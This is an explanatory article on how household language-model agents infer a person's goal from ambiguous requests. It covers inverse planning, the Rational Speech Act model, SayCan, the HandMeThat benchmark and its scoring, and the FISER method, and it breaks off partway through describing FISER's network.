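# Inferring Intent Before Acting on Ambiguous Household Requests to Language-Model Agents

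## Ambiguous requests at home and the idea of inferring the goal first

In many recent household robots and software agents, a large language model, a program trained to predict text, decides how to carry out requests made in ordinary language. A request is ambiguous when it fits more than one action or leaves out something the agent needs to choose one. Suppose someone filling a kettle says "pass me that from the shelf", and the shelf holds a mug and a vase. The request could refer to either object, and the robot is able to lift either one.

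The agent has three choices. In literal execution, it acts on any reading that satisfies the words and hands over whichever object it reaches first. In goal inference, it estimates what the person is trying to achieve, concludes that someone with a full kettle probably wants tea, and hands over the mug. It can also ask a clarifying question ("the mug or the vase?"), which takes a moment of the person's time and a little patience.

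Some current systems follow a rule to ask when a request is unclear. In *CIRRA* (2026), a language model compares each action in a request with the robot's list of skills and with the locations in the home. If the action does not match exactly one skill, or the place is missing, the robot asks the person a question with candidate answers instead of inferring the rest. *ZeroHero* (2026) uses a similar rule in a text-only household. The prompt for its expert model, whose actions a smaller model learns to copy, tells it to ask for missing information rather than guess, and to act once it has used its allowance of questions. A robot like this will seldom fetch the vase by mistake, but it will ask many questions that a flatmate would not. Deciding whether a given question is worth asking takes a separate calculation.

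### Why people leave things out

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) described conversation as a joint effort in which each side expects the other to contribute what their shared purpose needs. He sorted these expectations into four groups of maxims: give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

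Grice also gave each group a parallel in physical help. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects to be handed four, rather than two or six. A person who needs sugar for a cake does not expect salt. A person mixing ingredients does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth might be welcome later. The oven cloth example illustrates most of the case for goal inference, because whether the cloth helps depends on how far the cake has got, and the helper has to notice that unprompted.

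Requests are naturally short when the helper can see what the speaker is doing. If someone has just filled a kettle in full view, the word "mug" would add little. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for such requests: speakers assume that the listener already knows something of their aims, and they balance accuracy against effort. In their example, a woman has been putting books into a box one by one when she says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" A helper who had watched her would look for the remaining books.

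In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) use Grice's scheme to classify unclear requests. An incomplete request omits critical information and so violates quantity, while an ambiguous one has several plausible readings and so violates manner. The labels are useful, but calling these requests violations assumes a listener who lacks the context. "Pass me that from the shelf" is as informative as it needs to be for a flatmate who saw the kettle, but not for a robot that came in a minute later, or one that recorded the kettle and inferred nothing from it.

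Grice defined his central notion, implicature (meaning one thing by saying another), for statements. Requests fall outside that definition, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* treats them as similar in many important ways. The same entry reports objections to his account that also apply to household requests. The maxims can clash, they often fail to pick out one interpretation, and speakers frequently have aims other than efficient communication. A person may also be vague because they have not made up their mind. An agent that assumes every missing word was too obvious to say will infer intentions where the person was only careless.

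### What the agent may be unsure about

It helps to separate four doubts, because knowing the goal removes some of them and leaves others untouched.

A request may leave the object unclear. "Can you get that?", an example from Saad and colleagues, gives an action but doesn't identify the object. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses "I'm thirsty" as a test case. Unusually, the person has more or less stated the goal here, but the agent still has to find a cup or a drink that serves it.

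The ambiguity may instead concern the goal, as with the kettle. "Goal" here means the person's whole aim, such as packing a picnic, which nobody tells the agent. A subgoal is the part the person wants help with now, such as getting fruit into the basket, and the robot's task is the concrete action, such as handing over one particular apple. An agent can infer the goal correctly and still choose the wrong task.

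Preferences are harder to infer than goals. In a case that Wan and colleagues describe, one more piece of fruit would complete the picnic, and the refrigerator holds several kinds. Any of them would satisfy the goal, but the person may want an apple today rather than a banana. Even an agent that knew the goal perfectly would need to know this person's habits, or ask, to choose the right fruit.

Finally, a request may lack a detail of the action. Requests in *ZeroHero* may omit the destination, the number of objects, or a required treatment. Inferring the goal helps with some of these details but not others. If the goal is a dinner party, an agent may be able to infer the number of plates from the number of guests, but it can't infer which cupboard the clean plates belong in.

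### Inferring a goal from a kettle

The usual formal model of goal inference, inverse planning, comes from cognitive science. Planning means choosing actions to reach a goal, and inverse planning means inferring which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, built computer models of this kind and compared them with the judgements of people who watched animated figures move through simple mazes. The models predicted those judgements well, which is good evidence about how people infer goals in mazes but weaker evidence about how they do so in kitchens.

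The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's goal from their actions. For each goal, it multiplies the prior, the goal's probability before the agent has seen anything, by the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would act as this one did. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one, which gives the posterior.

Say that tea and flower arranging are the only two candidates, with a prior of 0.5 each. A person who wants tea fills the kettle with probability 0.8. A person arranging flowers does so with probability 0.1. Then:

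P(tea | kettle) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

If tea means the mug and flowers mean the vase, the mug has a probability of about 0.89 and the vase 0.11. The request has not affected these probabilities so far, since its words fit both objects equally well. The shift comes entirely from the eight-to-one ratio of the two likelihoods. When that ratio is one to one, the agent learns nothing from watching. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cook fetching two raw eggs, which could be for either a frittata or a soufflé.

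A different prior can reverse this result. If a guest has just arrived with a bouquet and the agent gives flowers a prior of 0.9, the same evidence from the kettle raises the probability of tea to only 0.47.

A wrong likelihood is more dangerous, because the agent's answer looks just as confident. In a household with a boiling-water tap, a person might use the kettle mostly to carry water to vases. For this person the true likelihoods are reversed, 0.1 for tea and 0.8 for flowers, and the correct posterior for the mug is 0.11. An agent that models the person as an ordinary tea drinker still computes 0.89. Its arithmetic is correct, but it will usually bring the wrong thing. More evidence makes the error worse. If the person makes a second trip to the tap and the agent treats it as independent evidence, its confidence in the mug rises to 0.98.

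Baker and colleagues' models use a planner to calculate the likelihoods. Each step through the maze takes effort, and the figure picks routes to its goal that need less effort more often than those that need more. A parameter, β, sets how reliably it does so. When β is high, the figure almost never wastes a step, so one detour is strong evidence of a different goal. The figure is also assumed to see its whole surroundings. A person at home may have forgotten the clean mug on the draining board, and an observer who assumes they know it is there will infer the wrong goal from their behaviour. The list of candidate goals is another weak point because the posterior adds up to one even when the true goal is missing from the list.

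While inverse planning infers a person's goal from their actions, pragmatic inference works out what they mean from their choice of words over the alternatives. "Can you pass the salt?", the example in Stanford SOIL's *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework*, would be pointless as a question about someone's ability, so the listener takes it as a request. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out the standard mathematics in three layers. A literal listener spreads belief over every meaning the words fit. A speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the right meaning, but weighs this against the effort of saying them. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer which meaning would have led the speaker to choose those words.

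The effect appears if someone else's mug is added to the table, so that the room holds two mugs and one vase, and the speaker chooses between "the mug", "the vase" and "that from the shelf". For a person who wants the vase, "the vase" always leads the literal listener to it, while "that from the shelf" does so half the time. With effort set to zero and phrases chosen in proportion to how often they succeed, this person says "that from the shelf" with probability 1/3. For a person who wants the mug on the shelf, "the mug" and "that from the shelf" each succeed half the time, so the probability is 1/2. With equal priors, the wording alone therefore favours the shelf mug over the vase by three to two, a probability of 0.60. Combined with the eight-to-one evidence from the kettle, the odds become twelve to one, or about 0.92. The gain is modest, and it depends on the speaker weighing alternative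 phrases, which people with their hands full may not do.

### Where the language model comes in

A language model that serves as an agent's planner reads the request and a description of the scene, then chooses the next action from a fixed list for the agent to carry out. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) give a simulated robot tools such as Look-Around, Move-To, Grab and Place. The model calls one tool at a time, reading a short text report of each outcome, until it declares the task finished. The reports show when an action is impossible. Grab, for example, fails if the object does not exist or is out of reach, or if the robot's hand is full. But the reports don't show whether an action was what the user wanted, so if the robot picks up the vase when the user meant the mug, the model still receives a report of success.

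*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) tested SayCan, the best-known early system of this type, in an office kitchen at Google. For each skill the robot had learned, such as "pick up the sponge", SayCan multiplied the language model's probability that the skill was a useful next step for the request by a learned estimate of the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product and repeated the process. Over 101 requests in a replica of the kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 84% and completed 74%.

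Neither number reflects what the person was doing before they spoke, and SayCan's requests rarely required considering it. Wan and colleagues judge that the most ambiguous request SayCan solved came from a person who had spilled a coke and wanted something to clean it up. Only the sponge would do, because the other fourteen objects in the room, listed in one of SayCan's prompts, were eight drinks, four kinds of chips, an apple and an energy bar. Other requests, such as "bring me a snack", did leave a choice open. But human raters judged whether the plan could achieve the request as worded, so it made no difference which snack the person might have wanted.

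Ahn and colleagues also tried a variant of SayCan with chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The prompt contains a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes its own reasoning before it answers. In one of Wei, Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks a robot for something that isn't a fruit. A sponge would satisfy the literal request, but the worked explanation begins by stating that the user wants something *to eat* that isn't a fruit, and the plan fetches an energy bar. The added words "to eat" are an inference about the user's goal, made from the request alone. The SayCan variant writes similar explanations, but Ahn and colleagues illustrate it with only a few successful runs, which don't show how often it works.

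"Stating the goal first" can therefore mean three things. It may be a written step like this one, which needs no training but usually commits the model to a single goal. It may be a trained intermediate output, as in Wan and colleagues' network, which predicts the robot's task partway through its layers and chooses actions from that prediction. This requires training data labelled with the correct task. Or it may be a posterior over several goals, as in the kettle calculation. Only the posterior keeps the 0.11 probability for the vase, which an agent needs to decide whether a question is worth asking.

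### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether inferring the goal helps, researchers have to compare the success rates of an agent that does so and one that does not. The success rate is the share of episodes in which an agent does what the test counts as the person's wish. That wish has to be more specific than the words of the request. If any object on the shelf counts as correct, an agent that follows the request literally will always succeed, and inferring the goal cannot improve on that. HandMeThat, a simulated household test from 2022, avoids this problem by fixing a goal that the agent never sees.

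Both agents also need the same information. If one has a record of the person filling the kettle and the other has only the sentence, the result measures the value of the record. Saad and colleagues gave their 52 human participants the same information as one version of their agent, whose prompt contained two worked problems. But the version that performed about as well as people had seven examples with the reasoning written out, so it had more guidance than they did.

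The networks also differ in supervision, meaning the correct answers available during training, and this difference is easier to overlook. The plain network that Wan and colleagues use as a baseline learns only from actions, while their goal-inferring network also learns from labels that identify the robot's task. If the goal-inferring network performs better, the reason may be the extra step of inferring the goal or the extra labels. A baseline that trained on the same labels but didn't use its task prediction to choose actions would help separate these explanations.

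The cleanest test removes only the inference step and keeps everything else fixed. With language models, even this test is confounded, because a model that writes about the goal also writes more text, and so does more computation before it acts. Wei and colleagues addressed this problem in school mathematics by having models print a row of dots in place of reasoning or give the reasoning only after the answer. Both variants did about as well as no reasoning, so in that setting both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered. For household requests, the equivalent control would be an agent that writes something of similar length about the kitchen, without mentioning what the person wants, before it acts.

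## HandMeThat: a test with hidden goals and short requests

In *HandMeThat* (2022), Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum built a test that takes place in a household described only in text. A simulated person works towards a goal, stops partway and asks a robot for help. The robot is given her actions and her request, but not her goal. A program chooses what she wants before generating her request, so it can mark the robot's answer without a human judge. Wan later led the 2024 study with the books and the sofa, which used HandMeThat as its test.

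According to the paper, each household has 14 fixed locations, such as a refrigerator, a sofa and a sink, and typically more than 200 movable objects. *Supplementary Material for HandMeThat* lists 16 locations and gives an average of 230 objects. The goals come from BEHAVIOR-100, a set of 100 household activities that human annotators specified for simulated robots. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum merged duplicates, dropped activities that didn't fit their simulator, and rewrote the rest as 69 templates with blanks for details such as the kind of fruit or container. Filling in the blanks gives more than 300,000 different goals. The first version of the test has 10,000 episodes, of which 1,000 are for the final evaluation.

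### One episode from start to finish

The paper's own worked example starts with a sliced apple and an open jar on the table, a whole apple in the refrigerator, and a knife and a bowl in the sink. This is the initial state, s₀. The program then draws a hidden goal, G, from the template for bottling fruit:

∃y: jar(y) and ∀x: apple(x) ⇒ sliced(x) and in(x, y)

In words, some jar must hold every apple, and every apple must be sliced.

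A planner finds the plan with the fewest actions that reaches this goal, and the person starts to carry it out. She puts the sliced apple in the jar, walks to the refrigerator, fetches the whole apple and puts it on the table. Next she would go to the sink for the knife, but the program stops her here, after eight of her fifteen actions. The program picks stopping points at random, so full hands or an object out of reach aren't what prompt her to ask for help.

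Her subgoal, m, is now "bring me the knife in the sink". The subgoal is a description, and the robot must deliver a particular object that satisfies it. Finally, the program turns the subgoal into a request, u, which may leave out any part of the description. In this episode the request leaves out the whole description, and she says "Bring me that!"

The robot receives her eight actions and the request, but neither G nor m. It acts by typing commands such as "move to sink" and "pick up knife", and after each command it reads a line of text describing the result. The program also checks after each command whether the robot has satisfied the subgoal. Success earns 100 points minus one per action, and a robot that hasn't succeeded after 40 actions scores −40. In the fully observable setting, the opening text lists every object in the home. In the partially observable setting, it lists only what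 is at the robot's location, so the robot has to walk around and open cupboards to find the rest.

Following the request literally does not work here, because "that" could refer to any movable object in the house. An agent that chooses valid commands at random succeeds in at most 0.4% of episodes at any difficulty level, even with 40 actions.

### What the simulated person asks for

The simulated person prefers subgoals that save her work and are simple to describe. To measure the saving, the program compares how many actions she still needs now with how many she would need after the robot had helped:

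U(m) = V(s) − average of V(s′) over all tasks in A(m)

V(s) is the number of actions the person still needs to reach her goal from the current state s. A(m) is the set of robot tasks that would satisfy the subgoal, and s′ is the state after the robot has completed one of them. The average matters when a description fits more than one object. Receiving the knife would save the person three actions, whereas receiving the bowl would add one, presumably because she would have to put it down again. "The one in the sink" fits both, so its usefulness is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1.

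She then draws a subgoal with probability

P(m | s, G) ∝ exp[3U(m) − 1.5c(m)]

where c(m), the complexity, counts the details in the description. This is a Boltzmann distribution, a standard way of making better options more likely without making them certain. Each action saved multiplies an option's weight by e³, about 20, and each extra detail divides it by e^1.5, about 4.5. For the apple episode, Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum list five candidates:

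| Candidate subgoal | Actions saved, U | Details, c | Score, 3U − 1.5c |
|---|---|---|---|
| the knife in the sink | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| the one in the sink | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| an apple | −1 | 1 | −4.5 |
| a sliced apple | −1 | 2 | −6 |
| the bowl in the sink | −1 | 2 | −6 |

If these were the only options, she would ask for the knife with probability 0.99.

The table simplifies the costs. According to the supplement, a detail such as "large" or "in the sink" adds 1 to a description's cost, but the kind of object adds 1, 2 or 3 depending on how exact it is ("food", "fruit", "apple"). "The knife in the sink" therefore has a cost of 4, which lowers its probability among the five to 0.82 and raises that of "the one in the sink" to 0.18. If the program draws the vaguer description, both the bowl and the knife satisfy it, so a robot that delivers the useless bowl has fulfilled the request. The paper's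 definitions of difficulty don't allow for this case, because they assume that everything that satisfies m is useful.

### How she words it

For the wording, HandMeThat uses the Rational Speech Acts model. In the kettle example one round of its reasoning was enough. HandMeThat repeats it, so that each new speaker anticipates the previous listener:

L₀(m | u) ∝ l(u, m) · P(m)

Sₖ(u | m) ∝ exp[α(log Lₖ₋₁(m | u) − α′c(u))]

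Lₖ(m | u) ∝ Sₖ(u | m) · P(m)

The first line defines the literal listener, where l(u, m) is 1 if everything that satisfies the subgoal also fits the request, and 0 otherwise. P(m) is the listener's prior. The second line defines the speaker, who favours requests from which the previous listener would recover m with high probability. The term c(u) penalises a request for the details she has to mention. α = 2 sets how strongly she favours the better phrase, and α′ = 1 sets the weight of the penalty. The third line defines the pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule to the speaker. The program runs ten rounds (k = 10) and draws the request from the last speaker.

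An example from Wan and colleagues illustrates the effect. There are books all over the room and one coat, which lies on the sofa. Either a book or the coat would help the person, who says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" If she had wanted the coat, she could have said "the coat", so she probably wants the book on the sofa.

One round can be worked by hand with three equally likely meanings: a book on the sofa, a book on the shelf, and a coat on the sofa. Each detail in a phrase adds 1 to its length penalty c, and the speaker cannot say only "that". With α = 2 and α′ = 1, the speaker's weight for a phrase is L₀² × e^(−2c), where L₀ is the literal listener's chance of picking the right meaning.

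If she wants the book on the sofa, "from the sofa" leaves the literal listener with two options, so its weight is (1/2)² × e^(−2) = 0.034. "The book" also leaves two options, so it has the same weight. "The book from the sofa" leaves only one option but has a cost of 2, so its weight is e^(−4) = 0.018. The weights add up to 0.086, so she says "from the sofa" with probability 0.034 / 0.086 ≈ 0.39.

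If she wants the coat, "the coat" works every time at a cost of 1, and its weight is e^(−2) = 0.135. "From the sofa" still has 0.034 and "the coat from the sofa" 0.018. The total is 0.187, so she says "from the sofa" with probability 0.18. A person who wants the book on the shelf never says it. The pragmatic listener therefore concludes:

P(book on sofa | "from the sofa") = 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.18) ≈ 0.69

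In the same example, the probability rises quickly with further rounds, to 0.85 after two, 0.96 after three and above 0.99 after four. By the tenth, "from the sofa" almost certainly means the book. Someone tidying a room probably doesn't reason through that many rounds about what the other person is thinking.

The result also depends heavily on the costs. If "book" and "coat" each cost 3, as exact kinds of object do in the supplement, while "from the sofa" still costs 1, a person who wants the coat also finds it easier to mention the sofa. The probability of the book then drops from 0.69 to 0.51 after one round. More rounds lower it to 0.50, at which point the wording is no help in telling which of the two she wants. HandMeThat also allows the bare "that", which costs nothing. Adding it to the equal-cost example makes it the most likely way to ask for the book on the sofa (0.56) and lowers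 the probability of the book after "from the sofa" to 0.60.

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum chose these constants to give the data a good mix of long and short requests, rather than measuring them in people. They describe the constants as the habits of one particular human. The sentences come from templates such as "Bring/Hand/Give me [description]".

### Four levels of difficulty

The program sorts episodes by what a robot would need to find the right object. Besides A(m), the definitions use A(u), the set of all tasks that fit the words of the request, and A(G), the set of all tasks that would bring the person closer to her goal. They also use A(r), the set of tasks that satisfy r, the pragmatic listener's most probable reading of the request.

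| Level | Definition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A(m) = A(u) | The words alone are enough |
| 2 | A(m) = A(u) ∩ A(G) | Other things fit the words, but they wouldn't help with the goal |
| 3 | A(m) = A(r) | Several useful things fit, and her choice of words indicates which she means |
| 4 | A(m) ⊂ A(r) | Even the best reading leaves in things she didn't mean |

"Bring me the knife in the sink" is a Level 1 request if there is only one knife in the sink. The sofa request is the usual example of Level 3.

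An episode that Wan and colleagues reprint in a prompt for a language model fits the definition of Level 2. The person takes a document from the cabinet, carries it to the sofa, opens a box there and puts the document in. Then she stops and says "Please give me the dusty one." The home contains more than thirty dusty objects, among them seats, kettles, a sock and a Christmas tree. But her goal is to get all the documents into the box. Two are still outside it, and only one of those is dusty. The robot should bring that one. (Both documents are lying on the sofa, where she is standing, so a flatmate might wonder why she was asking at all. This is what random stopping points produce.)

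Changing the request to "Please give me that" turns the same scene into something like Level 4. Either document would now fit the request and help with the goal. But if the program's hidden subgoal is still "the dusty document", a robot that brings the clean one fails.

### Why there is a second version

In a revised edition of *HandMeThat* (2023), Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum described two problems with the original data. It had too few training episodes, about 120 per goal template on average, and some episodes were impossible even for people to solve. For example, if someone packing a picnic wants a fruit and a drink but has so far touched only fruit, an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she wants milk or juice.

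Version 2 keeps 25 of the 69 templates and only "bring me" requests. It has 116,146 episodes, about 5,000 per template. New rules determine where the person stops, so that her earlier actions help the robot predict what she needs next. Each episode has an extra label for the part of the goal she is working on, such as getting all the documents into the box. Researchers can use this label in training.

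These changes made the test fairer but narrower. The 25 remaining goals involve only moving things, without slicing, cleaning or heating. Version 2 therefore can't include the knife example the paper uses to introduce the test, where the robot had to infer that a person handling apples needed something other than an apple. Most version 2 goals have the form "put all of these there", so a person who has just moved one document usually wants another.

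The levels also differ greatly in size in version 2. Version 1 had 2,500 episodes per level, while version 2 has 4,008 at Level 1 (3%), 78,488 at Level 2 (68%), 28,343 at Level 3 (24%) and 5,307 at Level 4 (5%). An average over all episodes is therefore mostly a Level 2 score. Weighting the four levels equally gives the human participants a score of 62.5% rather than 69%. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 400 version 2 episodes and avoided the imbalance by taking 100 from each level.

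### How people and simple programs did

Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum tested human participants, a hand-written heuristic and several neural networks. The heuristic looks for objects that fit the request and guesses one of the same kind as those the person has already handled. Unlike the networks, it has access to the true state of every object and the logical form of the request, and a built-in planner fetches the object it chooses.

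Seq2Seq (sequence-to-sequence) is a network that learns to imitate expert demonstrations by predicting the next command from the text it has read so far. It has no separate step for inferring the goal. To test how much perfect goal inference would help, two variants also received the person's true goal or true subgoal as a logical formula. The table gives percentage success rates in the fully observable setting.

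| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | | | | |
| People | 92 | 80 | 36 | 16 |
| Heuristic | 94.9 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 17.8 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.4 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Seq2Seq, given the goal | 17.9 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Seq2Seq, given the subgoal | 25.9 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 15.3 |
| **Version 2** | | | | |
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Heuristic | 100 | 64.0 | 39.2 | 29.2 |
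| Seq2Seq | 30.4 | 28.8 | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| Seq2Seq, given the goal | 26.0 | 34.8 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Seq2Seq, given the subgoal | 69.1 | 67.2 | 30.4 | 31.6 |

A network trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, almost never succeeded at any level. It chose from 15 to 30 valid commands at every step and received a reward only for completing the task, so its random early attempts gave it almost nothing to learn from.

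In version 1, giving Seq2Seq the true goal raises its success at Level 2 from 6.8% to 10.4%, and giving it the true subgoal raises it to 13.2%. Even with the subgoal, the network fails about seven times in eight, and most of those failures can't be due to misunderstanding what the person wants. Seq2Seq also fails more than three quarters of the Level 1 episodes, where the request is unambiguous, so its main weakness is finding the object and carrying out the steps.

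The gains from knowing the subgoal are much larger in version 2, where Level 2 rises from 28.8% to 67.2%. But Level 1 rises just as much, from 30.4% to 69.1%, even though it leaves nothing to infer. Much of the improvement could come simply from the subgoal's format, since a short formula is probably easier for a small network to use than a sentence that accompanies a description of 200 objects.

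The partially observable setting gives clearer evidence. The subgoal makes almost no difference at Level 1 (30.4% without it, 29.8% with it), but it raises success from 31.2% to 40.0% at Level 2, from 16.4% to 28.0% at Level 3, and from 12.0% to 28.4% at Level 4. The benefit grows with the ambiguity of the request, as expected if the network uses the subgoal to resolve that ambiguity. The goal alone helps less reliably. In version 1's partially observable setting, it lowered Level 2 success from 10.4% to 8.2%, although Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum write that the extra information improved results at every level except Level 1.

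In version 2, a network given the subgoal does much worse at Level 3 than at Level 2 (30.4% against 67.2%). This is also odd, because the levels should be about equally hard when the exact subgoal is given. One possible reason is that "subgoal" in version 2 can also mean the new label for part of the goal, and Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum don't specify which the network received. If it received the label, the label showed that documents belonged in the box, but the network still had to choose a document. Another reason, given by Wan and colleagues, is that Seq2Seq performs well on only a small number of goals, and Level 2 happens to contain many episodes with simple ones.

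### How much weight the human scores can bear

The human scores for version 1 come from 25 episodes per level in each setting. The participants, who included friends and colleagues of the researchers, first learned which locations, objects and tasks were possible. They could choose only one object. The Level 3 score of 36% is nine correct answers out of 25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57%. With so few episodes, the heuristic's small lead over people at Level 4 (17.8% against 16%) is not evidence that it does better.

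The version 2 scores of 100, 80, 40 and 30% are harder to interpret because the revised paper doesn't give the number of episodes. Ten episodes per level would fit all four scores, but 25, as before, would not, since 30% of 25 is 7.5. With ten, the 30% at Level 4 would be three correct answers, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 65%.

The same four percentages also appear in both settings. These do seem to be separate measurements, because successful episodes took an average of 4 to 5 moves when people could see the whole home and around 8 when they had to search. But in version 1, hiding the home reduced people's success from 92% to 76% at Level 1 and from 80% to 52% at Level 2, so it would be surprising if hiding it in version 2 had no effect at any level. Very small samples are one possible explanation. A later system that "beats people" at Level 3 or 4 is being compared with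 a human score that could easily have come out 20 points higher or lower.

The heuristic is a more useful yardstick. It simply guesses that the human wants more of whatever she has just been handling, yet in version 2 it scores within a percentage point of people at Levels 3 and 4, and 64% against their 80% at Level 2. In version 1 the same rule scored 28.1% at Level 2. The increase is partly due to the new goals and stopping points, which make her next need easier to predict from her last actions. A model can therefore do fairly well on version 2 by matching categories, so a good score doesn't by itself show that the model has worked out her goal.

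### What counts as the right answer

All of these scores measure agreement with a simulated speaker who talks as if the robot already knew her goal, because the formulas for the wording take the prior P(m) from her true goal. She leaves out any detail that a listener who knew about the apples could fill in. A real speaker may also overestimate what a listener has noticed, but she can usually see whether the listener was in the room.

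Some Level 3 episodes have no answer that the robot could find. The program classifies an episode as Level 3 when a listener who knows the goal would choose the right object, but the robot must first infer the goal from the person's actions, which sometimes fit several goals. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum acknowledge this as an artefact of their method. The correct method would use a posterior over all the goals consistent with the person's behaviour, computed for example by inverse planning, but they found this intractable for such a large goal space. Level 2 has a milder form of the same problem, since its definition also uses the true goal and doesn't guarantee that anyone could infer it. The new stopping rules in version 2 reduce the problem but don't remove it.

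At Level 4, the test marks one description as right even when other objects would have served the person equally well. Wan and colleagues defend such episodes with the picnic case, where the person may prefer an apple to a banana, and suggest that a robot with good prior knowledge of human preferences could still choose correctly. A robot could learn a real person's taste for apples over time, but the simulated person has no such history to learn from. When two documents are equally useful, "the dusty document" saves the person no more work than "the document" and takes longer to describe, so the formula gives it a lower probability, but the simulation still draws it occasionally. A failure on such an episode may therefore mean only that the robot didn't guess the outcome of a random draw.

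Some of the goals are also strange. In version 2, "loading the dishwasher" means putting certain dishes in the sink. "Putting away Halloween decorations" involves storing all of one kind of vegetable in a cabinet, and the template allows broccoli as well as pumpkin. A network trained on thousands of these episodes can learn the conventions, but a system that relies on ordinary knowledge of kitchens will sometimes lose marks for making the more sensible guess.

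The number of attempts also matters. With 40 actions, an agent could carry objects to the person one after another until the program registered a success. Wan and colleagues considered this unrealistic and allowed one attempt of four or five steps in their own experiments. The human participants and the heuristic had only one guess. Seq2Seq had the full 40 actions, but its successes took about four, so it doesn't seem to have benefited from repeated guesses.

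HandMeThat also leaves out gaze and gesture, although someone who says "bring me that" normally looks or points at something. However, the fully observable text makes the robot's job easier than it would be in real life, since it names every object and its condition, including whether it is dusty.

The robot also can't ask clarifying questions, although the software includes some, such as "Which color do you like?", "Where is the object you want?" and "Can you say it clearly?" The simulated person answers from her hidden subgoal, or replies that either is fine if the subgoal doesn't include that detail. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum turned this option off for the human participants, reasoning that no learning model of the time could ask questions, so the comparison would have been unfair.

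That decision matters most at Level 4, which HandMeThat defines as requiring more information. In version 2, the heuristic averages 24.4 points there by guessing, compared with 95.8 at Level 1, where what the person wants is known. If one question revealed the whole subgoal and lowered the score as much as ten actions, the heuristic could ask every time at Level 4 and average about 86 points.

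## FISER: naming the person's goal before choosing actions

Seq2Seq, the network that failed most HandMeThat episodes, generated commands directly from text. By contrast, a FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning) model must name the object the person wants before it chooses an action. Wan and colleagues proposed the method in their 2024 study, which included the example of the woman, the books and the sofa. They tried two versions, a small network trained on HandMeThat episodes and a series of prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest language models.

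### Which task, and which actions

Wan and colleagues treat the person's goal as a hidden cause of everything the robot observes. The goal is a set of conditions, such as all the pencils being on the table and all the documents being in the cabinet. The person works through these conditions one at a time, which produces her visible actions, τ. When she stops, she wants help with one unfinished condition, the subgoal p*. The subgoal leads to the robot's task, Gʳ, such as handing over one particular document, and the task leads to her request, u. (This subgoal is broader than m in HandMeThat's formulas, which described the object to bring.)

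The robot has to work backwards from τ, u and the current state of the home, s. Social reasoning, in FISER's vocabulary, means finding out which task the person is giving the robot. Embodied reasoning means finding the actions that achieve it. The basic version has one function for each:

TR(s, τ, u) → Gʳ

GP(s, τ, Gʳ) → actions

TR stands for task recognition and GP for grounded planning. An optional function, PR (plan recognition), comes before them and changes their inputs:

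PR(s, τ, u) → p*

TR(s, p*, u) → Gʳ

GP(s, p*, Gʳ) → actions

Despite its name, PR predicts only the current subgoal, because Wan and colleagues judged that recognising the whole plan is usually intractable.

Suppose the sofa holds a book and a coat. After boxing several books, the woman says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" PR outputs ⟨for-all, book, inside, box⟩, meaning that every book should end up in a box. Both objects fit her words, but only the book serves this subgoal, so TR outputs human-holding(book#0), meaning that the person should be holding book 0. GP turns this into four commands: move to the sofa, pick up book 0, move to the human, and give book 0 to the human. In the version without PR, TR has to find the pattern in her actions by itself.

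Each function passes on only a single answer, so the later functions don't receive her actions once PR has run, and GP doesn't receive her words once TR has run. If TR names the coat, GP will deliver it even if she wanted something else. The functions also don't record how likely the alternatives were, so a FISER agent has no basis for deciding whether to ask her what she meant.

### A network of five million parameters

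The trained version is a tiny Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with about 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wan and colleagues trained it from scratch because existing small language models couldn't take inputs as long as HandMeThat's descriptions.

The network has four inputs: the objects in the home, the person's actions, her request, and a record of what the robot has done so far. Each object becomes one vector that combines its kind, properties and location. The description of her actions uses these vectors in place of object names, so the network represents "book 1" the same way in her actions as in the room. The four inputs pass through nine layers, and after each layer a small module mixes information between the inputs.

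The network predicts the robot's task after the sixth layer. This prediction replaces the request as an input to the last three layers, which choose the next command. If the network also predicts the subgoal, it does so after the third layer, and the predicted subgoal replaces the person's actions as an input to the later layers.

A predicted subgoal has four parts: a quantifier (Q), the thing to move (S), a relation (V) and a destination (O). The network scores a combination as

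log P(Q, S, V, O) ≈ log P(Q) + log P(V) + log P(S | Q, V) + log P(O | Q, V)

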